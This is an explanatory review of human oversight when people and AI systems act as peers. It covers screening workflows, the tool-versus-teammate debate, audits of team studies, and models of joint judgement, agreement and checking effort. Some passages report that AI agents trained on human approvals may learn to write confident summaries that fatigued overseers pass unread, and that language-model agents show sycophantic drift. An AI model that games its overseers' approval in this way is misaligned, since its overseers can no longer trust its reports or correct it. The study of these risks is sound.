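# Oversight when humans and AI systems work as peers

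## What it means for a person and an AI system to be peers

A person and an AI system are peers when they work on the same decision, each forms a judgement and may object to the other's, and neither judgement automatically prevails. AI systems now read scans as second readers, assist flight crews, write programs alongside developers and hold named places in office teams. Previously, people treated such systems as tools, and a person gave the instruction, checked the result and was responsible for it. Researchers who study peer arrangements ask whether people who work beside an AI system rather than above it still oversee it, and whether anyone is still responsible for what the two decide together.

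In breast screening, for example, two readers examine the same mammogram, and either may recommend recalling the woman for further tests. Suppose the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, but the other reader, an AI system, marks a faint density and recommends recall. Screening centres send such cases to arbitration, in which a third person or a panel decides. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this set-up on the records of 50,000 women from two British centres.

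### Oversight, authority and accountability

Oversight means checking an AI system's work with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it. For example, a radiologist overseeing an AI reader needs to see the density it marked, have time to look again and be able to send the case onward. A coloured flag and a few seconds are not enough, even if the job description includes oversight. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI by a committee of the US science academies, repeats a stricter list from a NATO working group. For meaningful control, a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

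Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, which in the mammogram case belongs to the arbitrator. Real authority is actual control over the decision, and it usually goes to whoever has the information or takes the initiative. The two can end up with different parties without anyone changing a rule. If arbitrators cannot tell why the AI reader marked the density and so uphold nearly all its recalls, the AI reader has the real authority, even though the arbitrators still have the formal right to decide.

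Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly, and accountability is having to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. A hospital can give an AI system the task of reading scans but cannot make it answer for a missed cancer, so accountability has to rest with the radiologist, the arbitrator, the hospital or the manufacturer. Records help, but *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log of AI outputs creates accountability only when it reaches someone who can question, correct or sanction the decision.

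### A four-part test

Four conditions mark off a peer arrangement from other ways of working with AI:

1. Each side judges the case for itself.
2. Each side can start an action or raise an objection without waiting for the other to ask.
3. Neither side's view wins automatically when they differ.
4. The people in charge have set a rule for handling disagreement.

These conditions concern how a decision is made. A person and an AI system can meet them even if the AI system lacks the person's skills, legal standing or share of the blame, and a human can still have the final say. If a panel of radiologists settles the dispute over the mammogram, humans decide, but the radiologist who disagreed with the AI reader does not win merely by being human. A rule that the radiologist always prevails would also settle disagreements, but it would make the AI reader an adviser. Without a rule, whoever acts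 first tends to determine the outcome and so holds real authority by default.

When a person supervises an AI system as a tool, the person's view automatically prevails. In the classic form, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets the goals, monitors the machine, and steps in when something looks wrong. A border officer who confirms or vetoes a face-matching system's result works this way. The system's judgement is sometimes better than the officer's, but the officer's decision is final.

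An AI subordinate can be hard to tell from a peer because it may have a great deal of initiative. *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, by the consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), describes five ways people treat AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal as well as answering questions. People treat them as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. An intern drafts a client briefing and a manager corrects it. A service provider might be a procurement agent that runs a whole purchase within set limits on cost and risk, and sends exceptions to a person for approval. Both are subordinates because they can raise a problem, but the person they report to settles it. The danger with an expert is that the manager keeps formal authority over the decision but defers to the agent.

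The teammate role that Ferrazzi and Smith describe comes closest to a peer, since the system develops options and helps solve problems, though they insist that a human remains accountable for the outcome. They also observe that the same system can be an expert on a large data set and an intern in an unfamiliar situation. The test therefore applies to how a person and a system work together on a particular decision, so one result can't settle the question for a product as a whole.

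*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live clinical workflow in which the AI system was in most respects a peer of the human readers. Two human readers, joined by a third if they disagreed, decided whether to recall the patient without seeing the AI system's opinion. If they decided against recall and the AI system favoured it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the suspicious regions marked. The AI system could therefore reopen a case but could not recall a patient on its own. When the human readers chose recall and the AI system would not have, its opinion had no effect.

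Cockpits mostly fail the third condition, and can do so in opposite ways. An assistant that suggests an alternate airport in an emergency may give good advice without being asked, but the captain can ignore it. The National Academies also list AI that acts as a limiter on human performance. A system that blocks a pilot's command because it would overstress the aircraft is of this type, and its decision automatically overrides the pilot's. Both kinds of system can be on the same flight deck, so the pilot may outrank one machine and be briefly outranked by another.

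Pair programming began as a practice in which two people share one task, with one typing while the other reviews, and swap roles often. A coding agent that proposes its own changes and criticises the programmer's is closer to such a partner than a system that only completes lines of code on request, because it has both judgement and initiative. Such pairs often have no rule for settling disagreements, so the programmer either accepts the agent's change or deletes it. This formally leaves the programmer in charge, but an agent that writes code faster than the programmer can read it will gain real authority over any code the programmer approves unread.

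Many decision-support systems take too little initiative to count as peers. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on such systems, including their use in healthcare, and found them largely passive. Designers had concentrated on making the systems explain their outputs, which often raised users' trust without improving their decisions. The paper argues that an active teammate would need a way for authority to shift between person and system as the situation changes.

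### Tool or teammate

Researchers have long disagreed about whether "teammate" is the right word for any machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two pioneers of computing. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that a person interacts with and reaches decisions with cooperatively. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart imagined an environment that a person controls, with devices that extend the person using them. Graphical interfaces and programming environments descend from Engelbart's idea, while conversational agents and the unsettled questions about shared agency and accountability descend from Licklider's.

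The fullest official defence of the team metaphor is still the one the National Academies published in 2022. The committee conceded that the AI systems of the day fell well short of good teammates. It defended the word on functional grounds, defining a team as members who depend on one another to reach a common goal and who each act with some independence. An AI system could meet that definition, whereas a soldier's helmet or map does not. Thinking in terms of teams also leads designers to consider mutual support and back-up, which the committee expected to matter more as systems grew more capable. It answered the objection that only humans can be team members by pointing out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals.

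*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies team situation awareness, a theory of human teamwork, to AI agents and identifies where it fits poorly. The theory describes how team members come to notice the same cues, understand them in compatible ways and anticipate what will happen next. Among people, repeated interaction tends to correct mismatches in understanding, but an agent can revise its plan midway, give fluent explanations that have little basis, and behave differently after an update that its human partner never noticed. The person and the agent may then agree about the current state of the task while the person loses the ability to steer it. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often this happens, but it directly challenges the idea that good teamwork also provides oversight.

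*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a more hopeful version, in which an AI system would issue a warning about machinery, then join the staff meeting to justify it and discuss options for repair. Oversight would become critical discussion with the new team member. This could work where the staff know enough to argue back. But the quality of oversight would then depend on who argues better, and nobody would have the power to stop the system unless a separate rule granted it.

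The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known critic of the metaphor. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman mainly objects that calling computers partners obscures the fact that they are never liable or accountable, legally or morally. Neil Armstrong used plenty of automation to land the Lunar Module, but the module was not his partner. Shneiderman also objects that engineers who try to build a teammate imitate people and neglect what computers do better. For example, one team built a rescue robot that described its surroundings to the operators in text messages, when a photograph would have told them more in less time. Shneiderman prefers "supertools", which amplify human ability, and "tele-bots", which people operate from a distance.

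Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, shares Shneiderman's view of AI as a tool. He told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Can AI Make the Team*, that the word "partner" wrongly anthropomorphises AI. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the competing perspectives, reports that the tool view has many adherents but is not the majority position.

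The two camps disagree less about responsibility than their vocabulary suggests. The National Academies committee rejected the assumption that a team's members must be equal in responsibility or authority, and noted general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge. The objection about design is weaker than it looks, because a teammate need not resemble a person. The committee gave the example of disaster response, where nobody expects a dog or a drone to search as a human would. The remaining worry is that the word "teammate" itself leads people to expect too much of AI systems and check their work too little. Experiments can test this, and Ferrazzi and Smith cite one in which people caught 18% fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot.

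The tool view has a similar problem. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (March 2026), Shneiderman again called AI "just a tool (or a supertool)", and published a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people seek information. Shah agreed that AI is a tool, but thought the description might understate the practical stakes, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know, or shift credit in ways that hide who is accountable, as AI can. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of early agents in organisations, objects to "tool" because it suggests that an organisation need not rethink anything, and to "teammate" because it suggests a symmetry between person and agent that does not exist.

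*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, which ten researchers presented at BritCHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in London in November 2026, separates three questions. They are summarised in *Tool or Team-Mate?* by RC Trust, the German research centre of two of the ten. The functional question is what the system does and how independently. The normative question is what role it should have, who stays accountable and how much control people keep. The experiential question is how people perceive the system, for instance whether they trust it as they would a colleague. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but separating the questions removes much of the confusion between them. The National Academies were defending a functional claim, and the four-part test is also functional, while Shneiderman's point about liability is normative. People's perception of a system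 can also differ from its function or formal role. A radiologist may feel that the AI reader is a colleague even though the clinic's rules give it no say in decisions, and another may think of it as mere software even though its objections repeatedly cause cases to be reopened.

### What researchers have counted as a team

The confused terminology affects the evidence, because hundreds of papers report results about "human-AI teams". Two audits from 2026 examined what those papers had studied.

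*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 studies from 53 papers, found by searching three databases for work published before April 2025. Each study was an experiment with at least one person and one AI system. Hughes and Habli classified the studies by how team members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how communication flowed. Five types of team appeared in three or more studies each.

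| Type of team | Members | Roles | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI | Different | One member throughout | 18 |
| Ad hoc Dependency | Three or more | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | One person, one AI | Different | One member throughout | 6 |
| Paired Equanimity | One person, one AI | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
| Group Equanimity | Three or more | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

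The two Equanimity types resemble peers most closely, and they account for seven of the 53 papers. Even these studies differ from the mammogram example. Three of the four Paired Equanimity studies used games. In one, a person and an AI player passed a ball back and forth in the video game *Rocket League*. Either could take the lead, but they had no judgement to dispute. A quiz experiment in the Group Equanimity type is closer to the mammogram example. Three or four people and an AI system each chose an answer separately, showed it to the rest, and then worked towards a consensus. In the eleven Ad hoc Dependency studies, people and AI systems share leadership but divide the work. In one simulated reconnaissance flight, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer each led their own part. A generous count of peer-like studies would include these eleven and reach 18 of 54.

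The largest type, AI Assistant, is the same as the supervisor-and-tool arrangement, in which the system recommends and the person decides. Across all 54 studies, Hughes and Habli found 32 in which the AI system advised others and two in which it managed them. People advised in four studies and managed in 20. Hughes and Habli found no study of negotiation, because no experiment deliberately gave the person and the AI system opposing positions. The literature on these teams therefore has a large gap on how peers settle disagreements.

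A common definition requires that humans and AI systems bring "unique and complementary capabilities" and that the AI system act as a team member. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. Eighteen would be excluded because their AI system is an assistant, which counts only as a tool. The other seven, the Equanimity studies, would be excluded because their members' roles are interchangeable, even though these studies have the closest thing in the field to peers.

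These counts have limits. The search required the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed work on "human-autonomy teaming", a label common in aviation research. One author did the coding, and the cut-off date excludes most experiments with recent agents.

From a map of 419 titles and abstracts, Shi and colleagues chose 86 papers to read in full, deliberately picking varied settings where mistaken comparisons seemed likely. Judging by the abstracts, 74 of the 86 looked like core evidence, meaning direct observations of people working with AI in an identifiable arrangement. After full reading, they no longer counted 36 of those 74 as core evidence. Sixteen helped explain a mechanism without observing the arrangement in question, 12 were background or theory, and eight did not describe their arrangement well enough to reconstruct it. They added four papers that had looked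 marginal, which brought the core evidence to 42 papers.

Team language was a poor guide to what a paper had studied. Terms such as teamwork or coordination described the outcomes in 14 of the 27 studies with one person and one AI system, and in 20 of the 23 with several people working as peers around an AI system. Shi and colleagues give two medical examples. In one, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. A search for research on clinical human-AI teams would return both, but only the intensive-care study can show whether colleagues speak up to one another.

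Only 20 of the 86 papers stated who could see the AI system's output. Most of the others established that an AI system was present and visible, but not to whom. This matters for the four-part test because readers who don't know whether a participant saw the AI system's answer before giving their own can't tell whether the participant made a separate judgement or repeated the system's.

The audit's 86 papers were a deliberate sample, so its proportions don't describe the whole field. The categories were also hard to apply. When pairs of coders classified the same papers by type of arrangement, one pair agreed on nine of 16 and another on seven of 15, and a lead researcher settled the differences. This low agreement weakens confidence in the exact counts, but it also supports the broader complaint, because trained coders with the full text often could not agree on who was working with whom.

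Both audits lead to the conclusion that results about "human-AI teams" cannot simply be averaged together. An average makes sense when each study estimates the same quantity, but these studies estimate different ones. Advice experiments measure the accuracy of one person who may take or leave a suggestion, the *Rocket League* study measures the score of two players who share control, and the intensive-care simulation measures coordination among four clinicians. A combined figure would describe none of these. It would mostly reflect advice-taking while appearing to describe teams, because assistant studies outnumber the Equanimity studies 18 to seven. Averaging results about "trust" carries the same risk, because the word may refer to trust in the AI system, in a human colleague or in the hospital that bought the software.

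Shi and colleagues propose pooling studies only if the human relations in them are comparable and their outcomes concern the same level, whether a person, a team, a workflow or an institution. The papers must also show who saw, controlled and answered for the AI system's output, and what process linked that output to the result. These checks are useful even within breast screening. The live workflow described above hid the AI system's opinion from the first three human readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether telling the second reader who had read the scan first, a radiologist or an AI system, changed the second reading. Both studies use an AI system as one of the readers of a mammogram, but only the blinded workflow yields human judgements that the AI system could not have influenced.

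## Theory: when two equal judges help each other and when they check less

A second judge can add information the first lacks and catch the first's mistakes. Both benefits require the second judge to examine the case properly, but anyone who knows that a partner is also examining it has less reason to do so. Researchers who study perception and information exchange mostly assume that both judges make the effort, and calculate what a pair can gain. Economists who study teams examine whether the members will make that effort. Most of this theory concerns two people or two ideal reasoners, so its implications for a person and an AI system still need testing.

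### How much a second judge can add

A widely used model of joint judgement comes from an experiment on eyesight. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately judged which display had the odd patch. If their answers differed, they talked until they settled on a joint one.

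In the model that best fitted the results, each judge receives a noisy impression, x, of a true quantity, d, which here is the difference in contrast between the displays. The judge answers according to the sign of x. The usual size of the judge's noise is σ, and the judge's sensitivity, s, is 1/σ. Each judge tells the other a level of confidence, x/σ, and the pair adds the two confidences and follows the sign of the total.

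Each confidence averages d × s and has a variance of 1. The total therefore averages d × (s₁ + s₂), and its variance is 2 if the judges' errors are independent. Dividing the average by the spread, √2, shows that the pair performs like a single judge with this sensitivity:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair beats its better member only if the two sensitivities, s₁ and s₂, add up to more than √2 times the larger one. The weaker judge must therefore have more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger judge's sensitivity. Judges with sensitivities of 1 and 2 reach 2.12 together, slightly better than the stronger judge's 2. Judges with sensitivities of 1 and 3 reach 2.83, so the stronger one would do better alone.

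The loss arises because confidence combines the strength of an impression with its reliability. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain this with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. An umpire may be sure because the foot looked far over the line or because the view was good, and a colleague who hears only "I'm sure" cannot tell which. If the umpires could communicate the impression and its noise separately, they could weight each impression by its reliability. The pair would then reach √(s₁² + s₂²), which is 3.16 when s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, and is never less than the better judge's value alone.

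The 2010 paper compared four accounts of how a pair might decide:

| How the pair decides | Pair's sensitivity | Judges with 2 and 2 | Judges with 1 and 2 | Judges with 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Follows the judge with the better record | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Adds the two confidences | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.83 |
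| Pools impressions and noise | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 2.83 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members, which ruled out the explanations that pairs settle disagreements by coin toss or by following the member with the better record. The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one member's display. These unequal pairs showed no reliable gain, and most of those below the threshold did worse than their better member, as the confidence model predicts and ideal pooling does not. The gain also disappeared when members could exchange only their choices and a computer picked one member to settle each disagreement. Pairs who talked but never learned whether they had been right still gained.

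In the 2012 experiments, the noise always affected the same person, and pairs who talked did worse than their better member even though the difference in skill was obvious. One possible reason is an equality bias, a tendency to give both opinions similar weight whatever their quality. Pairs who could not talk but marked their confidence on a five-step scale did no worse than their better member. The scale is not a general remedy, because among pairs with equally good views, those who talked and used the scale gained less than those who only talked.

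This threshold matters for people who work with AI systems that keep improving, because once a system is about two and a half times as sensitive as its human partner, adding their confidences makes the pair worse than the system alone. Ideal pooling would still give the person's view some weight, but it requires each side to know how reliable the other is on the case at hand. An overconfident system makes the problem worse. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments in which pairs kept following the more confident member even when confidence was misleading. An algorithm described in *Does interaction matter?* has the same weakness. It adopts the more confident opinion without any discussion, and can beat both judges only if confidence tracks accuracy.

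All these gains shrink when the judges make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the summed confidences is 2(1 + ρ) instead of 2, and the pair's sensitivity becomes (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)). Two equal judges gain 41% when their errors are independent, 15% when ρ is 0.5, and nothing when ρ is 1. For judges with sensitivities of 1 and 2, a correlation of 0.125 removes the gain. A constant bias is even harder to remove. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out a version of the model in which the pair's bias is a weighted average of its members' biases, so if both members have the same bias, the pair has it too.

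Such a correlation can arise when a person sees the AI system's answer before forming a view. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a series of people judge a claim after seeing the same AI rating. If the rating is at least as reliable as each person's own evidence, rational judges repeat it. Their agreement then adds no information beyond the rating, but an outsider who counts the judgements as independent becomes more confident with each one.

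### Rules for combining two verdicts

Many joint decisions are yes or no, and the rule for combining the two judges' answers matters as much as their skill. In diagnosis, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. Suppose a person and an AI system each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent. Both read the scans of the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

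If either reader's flag is enough for action, the pair misses a true case only when both readers miss it, with probability 0.15 × 0.15, so sensitivity rises to 0.978. But both must clear a healthy person, so specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.903. If both must flag, the same calculation gives lower sensitivity and higher specificity. For arbitration, the table assumes a third reader who is as accurate as the other two and independent of them.

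| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Sent to third reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 0.850 | 0.950 | 85 | 495 | 0 |
| Act if either flags | 0.978 | 0.903 | 98 | 965 | 0 |
| Act if both flag | 0.723 | 0.998 | 72 | 25 | 0 |
| Third reader settles every disagreement | 0.939 | 0.993 | 94 | 72 | 966 |
| Person's flag stands; third reader settles cases only the AI flags | 0.958 | 0.948 | 96 | 519 | 483 |

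Acting on either flag finds 13 more cases than one reader does but raises 470 more false alarms. That may be a good trade if the next step is a harmless test, and a terrible one if it is surgery. Requiring both flags suits actions that are dangerous when taken in error, such as deleting a database. Arbitration finds more cases than a single reader and raises fewer false alarms, but it adds almost a thousand readings, and only about 26 of the people in them have the disease. The rule in the last row, a simplified form of the live breast-screening workflow described earlier, finds slightly more cases than full arbitration with half the extra readings. But it keeps all 495 of the person's false alarms, and the third reader adds about 24 more among people flagged only by the AI system.

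These figures assume that the arbitrator makes a fresh judgement. If the arbitrator always sides with the AI reader, the result is the same as using the AI reader alone, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, however many people take part. Likewise, always siding with the person gives the same result as using the person alone. The real authority described earlier therefore affects accuracy as well as who is in charge.

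Arbitration also cannot help with errors that both readers make, because nobody disputes them. With independent readers, about two of the 100 true cases get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about nine do, and acting on either reader's flag adds only half as much sensitivity. A low rate of disagreement may mean that both readers are good or that both miss the same cases, and an arbitrator who sees only the disputed cases can't tell which.

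### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Peers can also talk a disagreement through without a third party. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people's estimates of an event's probability must be equal under two strict conditions. They must start from the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates must be common knowledge, meaning that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

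The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people have in common knowledge. The first person's estimate is the same throughout that set, whatever private evidence that person holds, so the probability of the event across the whole set must equal that estimate. The same reasoning applies to the second person, so the two estimates are equal.

In Aumann's example, two people each privately toss the same coin once, without knowing its bias. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, an estimate of 2/3 might rest on one toss or on four. They then need further rounds of exchange because, like the umpires, they can't tell from a single number how much evidence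 is behind it.

Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two reasoners can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. The result still assumes that both are honest and perfectly rational and have the same prior beliefs.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced perfect rationality with a weaker condition, and had people and machine-learning models in mind. They imagine a doctor who works with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Their protocol has five steps:

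1. The model and the doctor each see their own information about the patient, and the model gives a probability.
2. The doctor takes that figure into account and replies with another.
3. The model revises its figure, and the two continue to alternate.
4. They stop when two successive figures lie within a chosen distance ε.
5. Both learn the true outcome and go on to the next patient.

The condition is called conversation calibration. Among all the cases in which the doctor has just said 40% and the model answers 70%, 70% of the patients must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates and for the doctor's replies to the model. If both sides meet this condition over enough cases, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of cases, and their final estimates are more accurate than either side's first estimate.

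The limit follows from squared error, the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome. When a calibrated party answers with a forecast more than ε away from its partner's, the new forecast's squared error is at least ε² lower on average. As long as more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going, each round cuts the average squared error across all cases by at least ε²δ. That average starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

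The guarantee allows too many rounds to be useful to a doctor in practice. The limit is 1,000 rounds for the two to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases. If they exchange only recommended actions, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, where ε now measures how much value each thinks it would lose by accepting the other's choice. Real conversations may end much sooner.

The other assumptions are also hard to meet. Collina and colleagues provide a method that converts any predictive model into one that meets the assumptions about it, but nobody can do the same to the doctor. In much of medicine, doctors can't learn the outcome after every case, because a woman who isn't recalled may not discover for years whether she had cancer. People also fail to pool much of what they know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which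 prices reflected nearly all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. In the paper's own experiment, AI traders also struggled when they had to reason through more than two steps about what the others knew.

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) measured how language models break the calibration assumption. Two AI agents each saw a map of the same maze with half the squares hidden, and took turns sending each other short messages about the next move. The researchers tried four OpenAI models, the newest from the GPT-5.4 family. Stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move for three of the models, and helped only a little for the fourth. The researchers modelled two likely faults, overconfidence and a sycophantic tendency to move towards whatever figure the other agent had just given. After they trained a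 simple correction on past conversations, success at least doubled for every model.

Part of that improvement came from favoring two moves rather than from better communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for one of the smaller models, a crude rule that suppressed the other two moves did about as well as the correction. The study also included no people, so it shows that these models are poor partners for the protocol but not how a person would respond to them.

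Even perfect agreement can leave both sides wrong. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coin flips and have to estimate the chance that the results match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, but they would have known the answer for certain if they had told each other what they saw. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some problems where ten well-chosen bits would allow the best decision, two parties can agree immediately and obtain about 3% of the maximum value. Continuing to talk until no further exchange would change their minds gives a better guarantee, but can take longer than telling each other everything.

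Theorists have found conditions under which agreement does bring accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a proof that two sides who closely agree are close to the best joint estimate if their information is substitutable, meaning roughly that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The coins are the opposite case, since each is useless without the other. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a more modest result that doesn't need this condition, which is that two ideal reasoners who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both sides' data. A linear formula also cannot predict whether the coins match, so the two results are consistent.

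Two judges can also agree on the wrong action because they exchange recommendations instead of probabilities. In an example from Shi, Hussing and colleagues, one judge holds the first and third clues and a partner holds the second, and the meaning of each later clue depends on the earlier ones. The first clue puts the probability at 70%, the second lowers it to 55%, and the third lowers it to 45%. If the judges tell each other these probabilities, they correctly decide against acting. If they exchange only recommendations, the first judge says "act", and the partner, at 55%, also says "act". The first judge learns nothing about the second clue and so cannot use the third, and they wrongly agree to act. With these numbers, this happens in a quarter of cases. An AI reader that shows a radiologist only the word "recall" could lose information in the same way.

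### When a partner makes people check less

The calculations so far hold each judge's effort fixed. Suppose one person catches 80% of the errors in a document. Two people who each kept up that rate would together catch 96%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is worse than the single checker. To match the single checker, each must catch about 55%, which is the value of e that solves 1 − (1 − e)² = 0.8. These figures assume that the two people miss errors independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, each must catch about 64%.

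An AI checker's effort doesn't drop because it has a partner, so in a mixed pair only the person's effort changes. If a person would catch 80% of errors alone and the system catches half, the person must still catch 60% for the pair to reach 80%. If the system catches 70%, the person needs to catch only a third. The better the system, the more the person's effort can fall without the pair doing worse than the person would alone. If an update then cut the second system's catch rate to 10% while the person still caught a third, the pair would catch only 40%, and its earlier results would not have shown that risk.

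Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the standard economic account of why team members slack off. In Border's (2004) teaching notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, members can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort. If they divide the output among themselves, each bears the whole burden of working harder but receives only part of what the extra work produces, so all of them do too little. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who can withhold money from the whole team when results are poor, so that anyone who slacks off loses far more than a small share of the missing output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that this remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk.

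An AI system has no pay to lose, but the human half of the argument still applies. Let V be the harm done by an undetected error, b the share of that harm the person answers for, and a the share of errors the AI system catches. Each extra error the person would catch is then worth b × V × (1 − a) to them. If the system catches half of the errors and the employer treats a miss as half the person's fault, the reward for checking is a quarter of what it would be for someone working alone. The reduction due to the AI system is reasonable, because there are fewer errors left to find, but the reduction due to shared blame is a true diffusion of responsibility, because a miss does as much harm as ever. A hospital could reduce this diffusion by recording each reader's verdict separately, so that it can tell who missed an error.

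A supervisor with the undisputed last word can also check less. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled a principal who has the formal right to choose a project and an agent who proposes one. Both try to find out which project is best. The principal decides if they learn the answer and otherwise approves whatever the agent proposes. If the principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the agent determines 72% of decisions, although the principal formally makes all of them.

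The better the agent is, the less reason the principal has to investigate. If the agent's favourite project is also best for the principal with probability α, the benefit of becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe. When α and e are both 0.9, that is 0.19, less than a fifth of the benefit if the agent had nothing to offer. Someone who supervises a capable and well-behaved AI system is in that position. Putting the person formally in charge therefore does not restore the motive to check, and on this account supervisors differ less from peers than their formal roles suggest.

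### The supervisor with nothing to do

Incentives are only part of the case against relying on supervisors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job while taking away the practice that would prepare them for it. The National Academies committee summarises her point alongside later findings that more automation generally improves results while all is well, but makes people slower to notice a failure and less able to take over. People with other tasks also turn to them, since automation is often meant to free their attention.

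Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to approve one step after another, each with a long trail of plans, tool calls and explanations. They soon develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Their skills also fade because the agent does the work that used to keep them in practice. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

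This position paper draws much of its support from studies of AI use in general and from developers' accounts of their own boredom, and it does not compare supervisors with peers. But several of its remedies would make a supervisor's job more like a peer's. Two of them are having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, which meets the first condition of the four-part test, and having them regularly do the task without help. A working peer does the first of these as part of the job, and so constantly practises the judgement needed for oversight.

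Older research on automation gives this idea qualified support. The National Academies committee reports that periods of manual work made operators more engaged, improved the joint performance of person and machine, and helped people keep their skills. It also found that sharing a task at intermediate levels of automation kept people better informed than full automation did, but generally not well enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop. Giving the person part of the work may therefore not be enough. The evidence favours having the person sometimes do the whole task, which a peer who only comments on the AI system's drafts would not do.

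### Rival predictions

The models of accuracy predict that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone when their abilities are close and their errors differ. The pair should lose that advantage when one is far more accurate, when the person sees the AI system's answer first, or when the two can exchange only verdicts. Tests of these predictions need to record each side's judgment separately before the exchange, because joint accuracy alone cannot show whether the person contributed anything.

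The dispute about effort comes down to how many errors the person would catch without the AI system's help. If the AI system performs equally well in both roles, and the person's misses overlap with the system's to the same degree, the better arrangement is simply the one in which the person catches more. Researchers can measure this by planting known errors, including some that the AI system has approved. Free-riding and idleness then predict different results:

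| Test | If free-riding matters most | If idleness matters most |
|---|---|---|
| First hours of work | Peers catch fewer errors than supervisors who alone answer for the result | Little difference, because supervisors are still fresh |
| After months of work | The gap persists | Supervisors fall behind peers |
| Each person answers for a separately recorded verdict | Peers recover most of the loss | Little change for people already forming their own verdicts |
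| The AI system is switched off | People soon check as well as before | Former supervisors stay worse, because their skills have faded |

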